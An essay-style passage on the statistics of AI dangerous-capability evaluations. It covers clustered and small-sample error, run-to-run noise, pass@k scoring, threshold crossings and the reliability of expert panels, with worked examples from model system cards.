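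The individual challenge is a reasonable unit of analysis for a claim about those four competitions alone, but a claim about hacking challenges in general has to allow for other competitions being easier or harder. We have only four competitions from which to estimate how much difficulty varies between them.

Miller's formula understates the error when there are few clusters. With a single cluster, it always gives a standard error of zero, because the deviations from the overall score add up to zero and the pair terms exactly cancel the ordinary variance. This would happen to any score on NYU CTF Bench if its items were clustered by competition series, since they all come from the same one.

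The failure is less obvious with four clusters. Suppose a suite has ten challenges from each of four competitions, and a model solves seven, five, four and two of them, for a score of 45%.

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 points | 30% to 60% |
| Miller's clustered formula | 9.0 points | 27% to 63% |
| Clustered, corrected for few clusters | 10.4 points | 12% to 78% |

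The last row includes two corrections. The first multiplies the estimated variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, assumed to be of equal size. This is needed because Miller's formula measures how far the competitions lie from their own average, which is closer to them than the true rate is, so the estimate is only (G − 1)/G of what it should be, or three-quarters in this case. The second replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution, 3.18 for four clusters, because a standard error estimated from four numbers is itself unreliable.

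Without these corrections, a 95% interval based on four equal clusters contains the true rate only about 81% of the time, even if the cluster averages follow a bell curve. That figure rises to about 93% with 19 clusters and 94% with 52.

The economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that the "few clusters" problem can occur even when there are many clusters. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50, and says that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate have one of 8% to 12%. TroubleshootingBench just reaches that minimum, but SRE-Bench is well below it. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated small clustered tests and found that Evan Miller's intervals missed their stated coverage. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster achieved it.

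### Corrections and their limits

Economists have developed more refined corrections for clusters that differ in size. Pustejovsky and Tipton's *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* uses a working model of the correlations to remove most of the bias in the variance estimate, then adjusts the t distribution to match.

The jackknife, which is easier to explain, leaves out one cluster at a time, recalculates the score and uses the spread of the results. In the example above, leaving out each competition in turn gives scores of 37%, 43%, 47% and 53%, and the usual scaling turns these into the same standard error of 10.4 points. *Jackknife Standard Errors for Clustered Regression* (Hansen, 2025) shows that a suitable jackknife estimate of the variance is never biased downward. Intervals based on the conventional formula can have zero coverage in the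 worst case.

Analysts can also adapt the bootstrap by resampling whole competitions, with all their challenges, instead of single challenges. *evalci* (2026) provides software that does this, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, resamples its task families in a similar way. The method preserves the correlation within clusters but does not correct for having too few clusters. In the four-competition example, it gives a standard error of 9.0 points, the same as Miller's uncorrected formula.

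A variant called the wild bootstrap handles few clusters better. *Standard Errors for Difference in Difference Regression* (Hansen, 2024) credits it to Cameron, Gelbach and Miller. In its common form, it randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each cluster's deviation and checks how often the new results are as extreme as the real one. But four clusters allow only 16 combinations of signs, and two of them, the original signs and their exact reverse, always give a result as extreme as the real one. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/16, or 12.5%, so no result can be significant at the 5% level.

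Collecting more clusters is the more reliable solution. At r = 0.5, the 52 procedures in TroubleshootingBench can never be worth more than 104 independent items, however many questions the scientists write about each one. Ten questions per procedure, or 520 in all, would be worth 95. Spreading the existing 156 questions over 156 procedures would make them worth 156 independent items instead of 78, but OpenAI would need three times as many procedures, which are the expensive part of the test.

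## Variation between runs of the same model

Because new test items are expensive, developers often run the ones they have several times. This makes a score more precise, but only up to a limit set by the number of items. Developers must then decide how to score items that a model solves on some attempts and fails on others. They can average the attempts or count the item as solved if any attempt succeeds, and the two methods can give very different scores.

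### Why the same model gets different scores

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory two runs should be identical.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, compared repeated runs of the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues that a model has to resolve. The runs differed even at temperature 0. For one model, the median pair first differed at the 56th token at that setting, and at the 5th token at the model's normal temperature. One cause is that the hardware rounds the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend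 on how many requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can decide which one the model picks.

Long chains of actions magnify these differences. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, a model had to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were the same, and then the wording of the model's reasoning diverged slightly. In one run, the model searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. The same can happen in hacking challenges, which also involve long series of commands.

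Faults in the test environment can also make scores vary between runs. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model on a set of command-line tasks under six limits on memory and processing power. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under the strictest limits and 0.5% with no limits. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than under the strictest ones. Some of that gain came from approaches that only work with plenty of memory. The engineers also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but did not measure this effect.

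Written answers need a grader, often another model, which may mark the same answer right one time and wrong the next. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini as a grader. They acknowledge that they did not formally check its consistency, but they expect any inconsistency to have a small effect.

Averaging over runs reduces only errors that change from run to run. A memory limit that stops the model on every attempt, or a grader that always rejects a correct phrasing, lowers the score of every run.

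### How much repeated runs can help

Suppose the model has a fixed chance p_i of solving item i in any one run. The score then varies for two reasons: some items are easier than others, and the model's luck changes from run to run. Miller separates the two:

variance of the score = ( V_items + V_runs / K ) / n

V_items is the variance of the chances p_i across all the items the developer could have written. V_runs is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the noise within an item. K is the number of runs per item, and n the number of items. More runs per item shrink only the second term, while more items shrink both.

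METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, near the limit of GPT-5's ability, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A hypothetical test suite might draw 40 items from this realistic mix, with the model solving the mixed items half the time.

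The expected score is 50%. Items that the model always or never solves differ from that average by 0.5, and the mixed items match it, so V_items is ⅔ × 0.5² = 1/6. Only the mixed items vary between runs, so V_runs is ⅓ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/12. With one run per item, the standard error is √((1/6 + 1/12)/40), or 7.9 points, the same as the binomial formula gives.

| Runs per item | Standard error as a measure of the capability | Standard error on these 40 items only |
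|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 points | 4.6 points |
| 2 | 7.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 4 | 6.8 points | 2.3 points |
| 8 | 6.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Unlimited | 6.5 points | 0 |

Eight runs cut the noise between runs by almost two-thirds, but they barely reduce the total error, because most of it comes from the choice of items. If a model always solves an item, rerunning that item doesn't show how the model would do on other items the developer might have written. One run on each of 60 items would give the same standard error as unlimited runs on each of 40.

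The true floor for METR's mix is probably a little below 6.5 points. METR runs each task six times, and a model that solves a task 90% of the time will succeed in all six runs about half the time. Some tasks in the "always" group therefore probably vary between runs too.

Repeated runs help more in Miller's earlier example, where run noise makes up two-thirds of the variance. Two runs reduce the variance by a third, four by half, and six by five-ninths. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

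Mustahsan and colleagues recommend spreading a fixed number of attempts over as many items as possible. The run noise in the score depends only on the total number of attempts, whereas the error from the choice of items falls as items are added. In the METR mix, 320 attempts give a standard error of 6.7 points when spread over 40 items and 2.8 points when spread over 320. Most dangerous-capability suites already use every available item, so developers can only add more runs.

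Treating 40 items with eight runs each as 320 independent results is the pooling mistake described earlier. It gives a standard error of 2.8 points, less than half the true figure. Miller warns against pooling, as do Mustahsan and colleagues, who give the correct split but elsewhere in their paper present the pooled formula as their standard error.

Another mistake is to run the whole suite several times and report the spread of the scores as the error bar. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this leaves out the error from the choice of items. A model that never changes its answers would get an error bar of zero. Wang says this mistake affects the confidence intervals in the paper introducing Terminal-Bench, the set of tasks used in Anthropic's infrastructure experiment.

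### Measured variation between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments on agents. They tested three open models with two kinds of agent software, each at its normal temperature and at temperature 0. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation of a single run's score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

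These figures look small because the suite is large. With 40 tasks of the same kind, the median standard deviation would be about 5.3 points, slightly more than the 4.6 in the worked example, and ten runs would typically span about 16 points. With 22 tasks, the median standard deviation would be 7.1 points.

Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that nine runs per agent are usually enough to detect a 2-point improvement. Their estimate accounts only for variation between runs, so it applies to the 500 tasks they tested and not to software work in general.

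That experiment used models much weaker than today's best and tested fixing software rather than attacking it, but biology tests show a similar pattern. For OpenAI's 2025 GPT-5 system card, SecureBio ran each of its question sets ten times and reported the average plus or minus one standard deviation. The standard deviations ranged from 0.9 to 4.1 points, and GPT-5 scored 41.4 ± 1.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test.

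The ±1.7 is the run noise of a single pass through the test. If SecureBio used all 322 questions and marked each right or wrong, run noise accounts for about 38% of the variance of a single-run score, and differences between questions account for the rest. On the same assumptions, the average of ten runs has a standard error of 0.5 points for those questions, but 2.2 points as a measure of virology troubleshooting in general, because the larger figure also includes the differences between questions.

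Mustahsan and colleagues measured the split directly by running each question 64 times. Their main test was GAIA, a set of questions at three levels of difficulty that require reasoning, web searches and other tools.

| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o score | Share of variance from items | GPT-5 score | Share of variance from items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 22.7% | 56% | 62.3% | 77% |
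| 2 | 86 | 23.2% | 66% | 54.2% | 75% |
| 3 | 26 | 6.6% | 30% | 44.2% | 63% |

Items accounted for more than half of the variance in five of the six cases, and for two-thirds in the worked example. The exception was GPT-4o on the hardest level, where it solved so few questions that its score depended mostly on which rare successes occurred. The same may well be true of a weak model on a hard hacking suite. Repeated runs reduce uncertainty only up to a point. After 1,664 attempts on the same level, GPT-5's 95% confidence interval still ran from 28% to 60% because there were only 26 questions.

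Developers can measure their own run noise more accurately from the results on each item than from total scores. Wang simulates five runs on 100 items, each with a 50% chance of success. The variance of the five total scores gives an estimate that is typically off by about 70%. Calculating the variance across runs for each item, then averaging over the items, reduces the typical error to about 3% with the same data.

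Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the noise. In Miller's example, the model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chances of being right are spread evenly across the questions from 0 to 100%. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong otherwise. The total variance of a single run stays the same, but all of it now comes from differences between questions, so averaging over more runs cannot reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also bias the score. If the chances are instead spread evenly from 33% to 100%, the average score rises from 67% to 75% at temperature 0.

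Bjarnason and colleagues saw the opposite bias in practice when one model resolved 31.4% of the issues at its normal temperature but only 20.4% at temperature 0. The standard deviation was 1.0 percentage point at both temperatures. In a safety test, such a drop would make the model look less capable than it is.

### Counting the best of several attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Testers don't know p, and putting the observed success rate into this formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Bjarnason and colleagues use an unbiased estimator that they credit to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen. For an item with c successes in m runs, it is

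pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures. The score for the suite is the average over its items.

For GPT-5, OpenAI ran each capture-the-flag challenge 16 times, reported pass@12 (the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts) and compared that figure with its thresholds. With 16 attempts, the estimator gives 0% for a challenge with no successes, 75% for one success and 95% for two. Suppose the model solves a challenge in 2% of attempts, so that the true pass@12 is 22%. The estimate will be 0% in about 72 of 100 tests and 75% or more in the other 28. The estimates average out to the true value, but each one misses it by more than 20 percentage points.

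ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI model, failed a simulated network attack in all 16 attempts reported in its original system card. When OpenAI ran 30 attempts with ChatGPT agent for the GPT-5 system card, it succeeded once. That single success raised the estimated pass@12 for the scenario from 0% to 40%. OpenAI attributes the better result to the larger number of attempts.

The error of a whole suite's pass@k score is harder to state. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for a fixed set of n items with one batch of k attempts each:

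variance = (1/n²) × Σ S_i(1 − S_i)

where S_i is the pass@k of item i. This leaves out the error from the choice of items. Bowyer and colleagues say it is unclear how best to build a standard interval that covers the whole problem, and suggest a Bayesian model instead. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) also describes a Bayesian method, which treats the success rate as an unknown quantity and remains informative after only a few trials. A simpler option for larger suites is to treat each item's pass@k estimate as its score and compute the standard error across items in the usual way.

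Suppose two hypothetical models are tested on 40 items. Model A follows METR's mix, always solving some items, never solving others, and solving the rest half the time. Model B solves each item in 10% of its attempts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score with one attempt | 50% | 10% |
| Expected score with the best of 12 | 67% | 72% |
| Run noise with one attempt | 4.6 points | 4.7 points |
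| Run noise with the best of 12 | 0.1 points | 7.1 points |

Both models score below a 60% threshold on single attempts and above it on the best of 12. The ranking also reverses, because retries don't help Model A on items it can never solve. Model A's best-of-12 score would hardly change if the developer reran the test, but the choice of items still gives it a standard error of 7.5 points, more than the 6.7 points for an average of eight runs.

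A model's score can vary widely depending on whether it measures average success, tasks solved at least once, or tasks solved every time. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (2026) reports an average success rate of 11% on CyScenarioBench, which then had 11 challenges, but the model solved five of them (45%) at least once. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested resolved 34.4% of its issues on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five.

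### Whether retries should count

The case for best-of-k is that an attacker can try again. If a model breaks into a network once in twelve attempts, the attacker may lose little more than computing time on the eleven failures. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. At a 20% success rate, the chance of at least one success in twelve attempts is 93%. But the Wilson interval for two successes in ten attempts is 6% to 51%, which puts pass@12 anywhere from 50% to almost 100%. More runs would narrow that range for this network, but would not show how often the model succeeds on others.

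The main objection to counting a success in any of several attempts is that someone has to recognise the success. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the flag proves that the attack worked. But a novice who asks why an experiment failed and gets twelve different explanations can't tell which is right without testing them in a laboratory. Multiple-choice questions are an extreme case, because guessing among four options has a 97% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in twelve attempts.

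OpenAI applied the same reasoning to software engineering in the GPT-5 system card. It scored SWE-bench on single attempts, averaged over four tries, because a real engineer doesn't see the tests that decide whether a change is correct.

Retrying an attack also risks alerting defenders, which OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking gives as one reason to measure how consistently a model succeeds. An average success rate is therefore more informative about attacks on well-monitored systems, while best-of-k suits attacks that someone can rehearse on a private copy of the target.

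The choice of k in pass@k is partly arbitrary. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has an 11% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts (pass@12), but an attacker who can make 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

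## Models near a threshold: passing and failing by chance

A threshold turns a rough estimate of a model's success rate into a pass or a fail. Sampling error affects that result mainly when the model's true rate is close to the threshold. The binomial distribution gives the probability that a model with a given true rate will pass.

### The chance of crossing a line

Suppose a developer writes 40 new items, runs a model once on each, and treats the model as a concern if it solves at least 20. The chance that a model reaches 20 is near zero up to a true solve rate of about 30%, then climbs steeply until it is close to 100% at about 65%. In a test without error, that chance would jump from 0 to 100% at a true rate of 50%.

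| True rate | Chance of crossing: 10 items, line at 5 | 40 items, line at 20 | 160 items, line at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 25% | 4% | under 1% |
| 40% | 37% | 13% | under 1% |
| 45% | 50% | 32% | 12% |
| 50% | 62% | 56% | 53% |
| 55% | 74% | 79% | 91% |
| 60% | 83% | 93% | over 99% |
| 65% | 91% | 98% | over 99% |

With 40 items, a model with a true rate of 45% has about a 32% chance of crossing the threshold (a false alarm), and a model with a true rate of 55% has about a 21% chance of falling short (a miss). With more items, the chance of crossing rises more steeply as the true rate increases. With ten items, that chance is between 5% and 95% for every true rate from 22% to 70%. This range of true rates narrows to 36–62% with 40 items and 43–56% with 160.

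A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% crosses the threshold 56% of the time because a score of exactly 20 counts as crossing. If crossing required more than 20, the model would cross 44% of the time. Anthropic uses both kinds of threshold in its Mythos 5.1 card. A model has to score above 0.80 on the long-form virology tasks, but it only has to match the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test.

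Lowering the line reduces misses but adds false alarms. With the line at 15 out of 40, a model whose true rate is 50% crosses it 96% of the time, but a model whose true rate is 35% also crosses it 43% of the time. Reducing both kinds of error requires more items, or more informative ones.

### New items and old items

The figures in the table are calculated as if the developer wrote new items for every test. In practice, developers run each new model on the suite they already have. The model has an expected score on those items, and only noise between runs moves its result across the threshold.

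With METR's mix of always-solved, never-solved and sometimes-solved items, the noise of a single run on 40 items was 4.6 percentage points. At that noise level, a model with an expected score of 48% solves 20 or more of the items in about 43% of single runs. Its average over eight runs reaches 20 or more about 13% of the time.

This improvement applies only to questions about these 40 items. Suppose the developer wants to know about the capability in general, and a model with the same kind of mix has a true rate of 45%. With a single run on each freshly written suite, the model would cross the line on 32% of suites. With unlimited runs, it would still cross on about 25%, because some suites would happen to contain more of the items it can solve. Repetition therefore removes less than a quarter of the false alarms.

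Developers can see run noise when they repeat the test, because a model near the threshold will cross it in one run and miss it in the next. An unlucky choice of items is harder to notice because the suite's own results don't reveal it. If the 40 items are a little too easy, every model's score will be a little too high, and the results will look consistent for as long as the suite stays in use.

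### Alarms from any of several tests

Few developers rely on a single suite. Suppose a developer raises an alarm if a model exceeds the threshold on any of five suites, and each suite has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. This can hold even though a model that is good at one biology test tends to be good at the others, because that similarity is in the model's true rates, while the luck in choosing items differs from suite to suite. If the suites shared a cause of error, such as the same faulty grader, the errors would be correlated and the overall figure would fall back towards 10%.

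The next table compares different rules for two models tested on five suites of 40 items, each with a threshold of 20 correct answers. The first model has a true success rate of 40% on all five suites, and the second has 55%.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Model at 40% | Model at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| One suite only | 13% | 79% |
| Any of the five | 50% | over 99% |
| At least three of the five | 2% | 93% |
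| All five | under 1% | 30% |

The majority rule does better than a single suite on both models because it uses 200 items instead of 40. Its serious weakness is that it works only if the model is about equally good at everything the suites cover. A model that could give expert help with just one dangerous skill would cross the threshold on only one suite of five, so the majority rule would not flag it. When the suites cover separate routes to harm, the any-of rule is safer. A developer can offset its false alarms by requiring a higher score to flag the model on each suite. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 10%, the chance on each of the five suites can be only about 2%.

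Evaluators can also choose the deciding result in advance. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on predicting whether virus shells assemble, using five conditions that gave the model different tools and data. The benchmark applies only to the condition in which the model has to reason without a specialised protein model or training data. The experts can still consider the other four results without giving the model four more chances to cross the benchmark by luck.

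### Taking the best result

Developers save copies of a model during training, called snapshots, and often test several. Anthropic bases its final judgement on the version it plans to release and on the trend across earlier snapshots. Taking the highest score from any snapshot would be simpler and more cautious, but each extra snapshot tested raises the chance that one scores high by luck.

All the snapshots take the same items, so they share any error from the choice of items, and only the run noise varies. If three equally capable snapshots each have an expected score of 48% on the 40 items, each has a 43% chance of reaching 20 correct answers, but the chance that at least one does is more than 80%. On average, the highest of the three scores is about 4 percentage points above the expected 48%.

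Developers have good reason to test more than one snapshot of a model, because refusals lower its score. Anthropic therefore took several of Mythos 5.1's scores on known biological weapons from an earlier version without safety training. Choosing the highest score across snapshots corrects for refusals, but it also favors snapshots that scored well by chance. A developer can separate the two effects by using one set of runs to choose the snapshot and a new set to score it.

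The same issue arises when one model makes several attempts at a task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, describes a task in which the model writes software to make a weaker model better at a text-based game. The threshold was 0.9. Opus 4.5's best attempt scored 0.975 and its average attempt scored below 0.9, and Anthropic counted the threshold as crossed because it used the best attempt. The choice between best and average made no difference on another task in the same set, making a piece of code run faster, where the best attempt reached 252 times the original speed and the average was also above the threshold of 100.

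For its RNA task, Anthropic compares the average of eight attempts with human scores. If it had counted only the best attempt, Mythos 5.1's one exceptional attempt at prediction would have put the model above the top human score, the higher of the task's two benchmarks.

As with best-of-k scoring, the best attempt is the right measure only if a user could identify it, which is easy when the task is to make code run faster. A threshold for the best attempt's score also means little unless the developer fixes the number of attempts.

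### Requiring success on every item

A rule can also make an alarm too unlikely. In the DNA screening test, a model designs DNA fragments for ten target pathogens, and a grader checks each design against five criteria. Anthropic's "low concern" level requires the model to meet all five criteria for all ten pathogens using at least one method. The "high concern" level requires the same for every method.

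If a model has a 90% chance of success on each pathogen and the results are independent, it succeeds on all ten only 35% of the time. It would need a 93% success rate per pathogen to have an even chance of reaching the low level. The rule involves 50 checks if each criterion is counted separately, and a model that passes each check 98% of the time would pass them all in about 36% of attempts.

Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, and did so only once. This is so far below the ten required for the lower level of concern that chance hardly affects the result. But a stronger model that can produce almost every design could still miss that level about two times in three. Requiring a perfect score makes sense for showing that a model is reliable, but an attacker may need only one pathogen. Anthropic intends to drop the test from future cards because it doubts what the results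 mean.

### Two virology tasks and a line at 0.80

Anthropic's long-form virology suite has only two tasks, and scores on it are very close to the threshold. The tasks, developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, test whether a model working as an agent can plan the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. A score above 0.80 out of 1 counts as a notable capability.

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the risk chapter in the model's April 2026 system card. The table also includes two near-misses from the Opus 4.5 card, both from tests of whether a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher or engineer.

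| Model | Test | Score | Line | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Hard software problems (21 of 45 solved) | 0.467 | above 0.5 | −0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Internal AI research suite 2 | 0.604 | 0.6 | +0.004 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Virology task 1 | 0.81 | above 0.80 | +0.01 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Virology task 2 | 0.94 | above 0.80 | +0.14 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Virology task 1 | 0.81 | above 0.80 | +0.01 |
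| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Virology task 2 | 0.87 | above 0.80 | +0.07 |

Anthropic gives 95% bootstrap intervals for the Virology Capabilities Test but no confidence intervals for Mythos 5.1's two virology task scores. Comparing those scores with the earlier model's gives a rough estimate of the noise. Between April and September, the task 1 score didn't change and the task 2 score fell by 7 points, even though Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1 generally more capable than its predecessors. If the two models were equally good at these tasks and the differences were pure noise, each score would have a standard error of about 3.5 points.

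That estimate rests on only two differences, and the drop may have other causes, such as a change in how Anthropic ran the tests. But if the estimate is roughly right, a model with an expected score of 0.79 would exceed 0.80 about 39% of the time, and one with an expected score of 0.81 would fall short just as often. The result on task 1 is therefore nearly a coin toss. A score of 0.87 is much better evidence because it is two standard errors above the threshold.

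The analysis so far covers only the two fixed tasks, which are almost worthless as a sample of everything involved in acquiring a pathogen. Mythos 5.1's average is 0.84 with a standard error of 0.03, but a 95% interval based on two numbers multiplies the standard error by 12.7 instead of 1.96. The interval therefore runs from 0.46 to 1.22, well past the top of the scale.

Other models have scored both above and below the threshold. According to *Section 2*, the scores in the April card's chart ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, so at least one model missed the threshold on one of the tasks by about 0.01. Another model scored 1.00, and it can't have been Mythos Preview, whose better result was 0.94. If these figures are right, an earlier model did better on one task than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was introducing as its most capable model yet. The tasks may be too easy to rank recent models, in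 which case small differences near the top come mostly from chance or grading details.

Anthropic applies the threshold to each task separately and states no rule for a model that crosses it on one task but not the other, so a developer could read such a result as either a pass or a fail. A model whose expected score is exactly at the threshold on both tasks has about a 75% chance of crossing it on at least one, but only a 25% chance of crossing it on both.

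### What followed from the close results

The 0.80 threshold matters much less in practice now. In February 2026, Anthropic changed its safety policy to put less weight on thresholds that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk (see *Section 2*). Anthropic was also already treating earlier models as able to help people who have basic training make known weapons. It applied the same protections to Mythos 5.1, and would have done so even if the model had scored 0.79 on task 1.

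The two close results for Opus 4.5 came from the older system. Treated as a single run, 21 out of 45 has a 95% Wilson interval of 33% to 61%, which extends well above the 50% threshold. The threshold applies to an average over ten trials, which would narrow the interval somewhat, but 50% would probably still lie inside it. Anthropic describes this result as just below the point where the test stops being useful.

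The score of 0.604 is a weighted average over several research tasks, with partial credit. If there were ten tasks of equal weight, a drop of 0.04 on one of them would have erased the margin. Anthropic had set 0.6 as a cautious threshold. Below it, Anthropic could be confident that the model was not a substitute for a junior researcher, while a score above it only meant that the model needed closer scrutiny. This is a sensible way to use a noisy test, because a false alarm leads to some extra work but does not settle the question.

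The extra scrutiny included a survey of 18 technical staff, mostly heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, who spent over two hours trying the model on their own work. One condition for ruling out the capability was that fewer than half of them thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher. None did. The 95% Wilson interval for 0 out of 18 is 0% to 18%, so the result is clearly below half even with this small panel, at least for similar employees. Two of the 18 called the model a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats, so the result also depends on how the question is worded.

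### When two models trade places

Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test moved by more than the virology tasks' narrow margin, but this did not affect any verdict. Anthropic rewrote its version of the test in 2026 to control how much newer models think before answering, then retested two earlier models.

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

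Opus 5 went from 3 points ahead to 4 points behind, a swing of 7 points. The choice of questions can't explain the swing if both versions use the same ones. Random variation between runs could explain some of it, but probably not all. SecureBio's ten runs with GPT-5 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If these models are similar, a swing calculated from four single runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Anthropic's scores should vary less than that because each is an average over several trials. Since the swing is at least twice the expected noise, the new thinking settings seem to have helped one model more than the other.

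Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful for the risk from known weapons, and the scores support that view. The lowest of the four is 0.55, while the experts' average is 0.221. With 322 questions, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so the lowest score is about 12 standard errors above the experts' average. That average is also uncertain, because it comes from only 36 people, but it would have to be wrong by more than 30 points to change the result.

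A change of 3 or 4 points would have been enough to change the result on the first virology task, where the score was one point from the threshold. Whether an error matters depends on how far the score is from the threshold, so developers should report both the size of the error and that distance.

### Whether other evidence makes up for noisy tests

Developers can reply that they don't base any decision on one score. Anthropic draws on automated tests, trials in which people attempt tasks with the model's help, attacks by outside experts and assessments by other organisations. Several independent findings that agree can be convincing even if each is noisy, for the same reason that the majority rule did better than a single suite.

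This is a good defence of the decision on known weapons, because one unlucky result would not have changed the conclusion. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the experts' average on the virology questions, scored above the threshold on both long tasks, and helped experts write scenarios that they mostly considered feasible.

This defence is weaker for the decision on novel weapons, where the automated tests and the human participants gave conflicting results and Anthropic relied mostly on the participants. As models become too capable for the automated suites to measure, such decisions depend on groups of human participants, which often have fewer people than the suites they replace have items.

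The three chemists' ratings, equivalent to two 3s and a 0, average 2 with a standard error of 1. With so few ratings, the 95% interval covers the entire scale from 0 to 4. Suppose a third of suitable experts would rate the model 0 and the rest would rate it 3. A panel of three would then unanimously rate it 3 about 30% of the time, and a majority would rate it 0 about 26% of the time. Readers could therefore get opposite impressions of the same model, depending on which experts were available.

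Anthropic also notes that no expert has yet rated any model at 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. A single rating of 4 would make this statement false, so whether it holds depends heavily on how many experts give ratings. If 5% of experts would give a model a 4, a panel of three would have an 86% chance of including none of them, and a panel of twelve would have a 54% chance.

Team exercises have the same difficulty. In one exercise, five biologists worked in teams with specialists in language models to devise a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the five teams included experts in plant disease. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best of the other teams beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic and its partner, Frontier Design Group, conclude that generalists can largely close the gap with the model's help. Five teams are too few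 to provide strong evidence for or against that conclusion. If expertise made no difference, the two expert teams would still come first and second one time in ten.

The panels were larger in November. In passages Mowshowitz quotes from the Mythos 5.2 card, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished in time without the model. In the earlier crop exercise, seven of nine said the same. The 95% Wilson interval is 57% to 93% for 13 of 16 and 45% to 94% for seven of nine, so the larger panel narrows the range only moderately. Mowshowitz doubts that this method will reveal in advance when a model overcomes its weaknesses.

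Expert panels can identify specific faults that don't show up in the ratings. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 recorded calculations wrong by a factor of ten and quantities that turned out to be guesses, among other faults. Another expert can check such a fault, so a single confirmed example is more informative than a single rating of 0. Specialists and generalists also reported independently that the model kept returning to the same design and seldom came up with new ideas. This agreement is better evidence for Anthropic's decision than any average rating.

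But the participants generally used the same early snapshot without safety training, and Anthropic suspects the snapshot's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final model's. If so, all the panels erred towards judging the model safe, and adding more experts would not have corrected the error. Anthropic says the problem modestly reduces its confidence. It restricted the model's help with advanced biology anyway, as it had with Mythos 5. The restriction limits the damage if the panels were wrong.

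Larger panels would still reduce the part of the error that comes from the choice of experts. If ratings were as scattered as those of the three chemists, Anthropic would need about 48 experts to reduce the standard error of the average to a quarter of a point.

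## When a jump between two models is noise or an effect of scoring

Developers often judge a new model by comparing its score with the previous model's. Both scores contain sampling error, so the gap between them is less certain than either score. Even a real gap can mislead, because some scoring rules make gradual progress look like a sudden jump.

### The error of a difference

If one model is lucky with its items and the other is unlucky, the two errors push the scores apart. Variances therefore add, even though we subtract the scores. Miller gives the formula for two scores from separate samples of items:

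standard error of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

With 40 items per model and scores near 50%, each score has a standard error of 7.9 percentage points, and the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of 11.2 points. A 95% confidence interval for the difference extends 22 points either way, so two models that score 40% and 60% may be equally capable.

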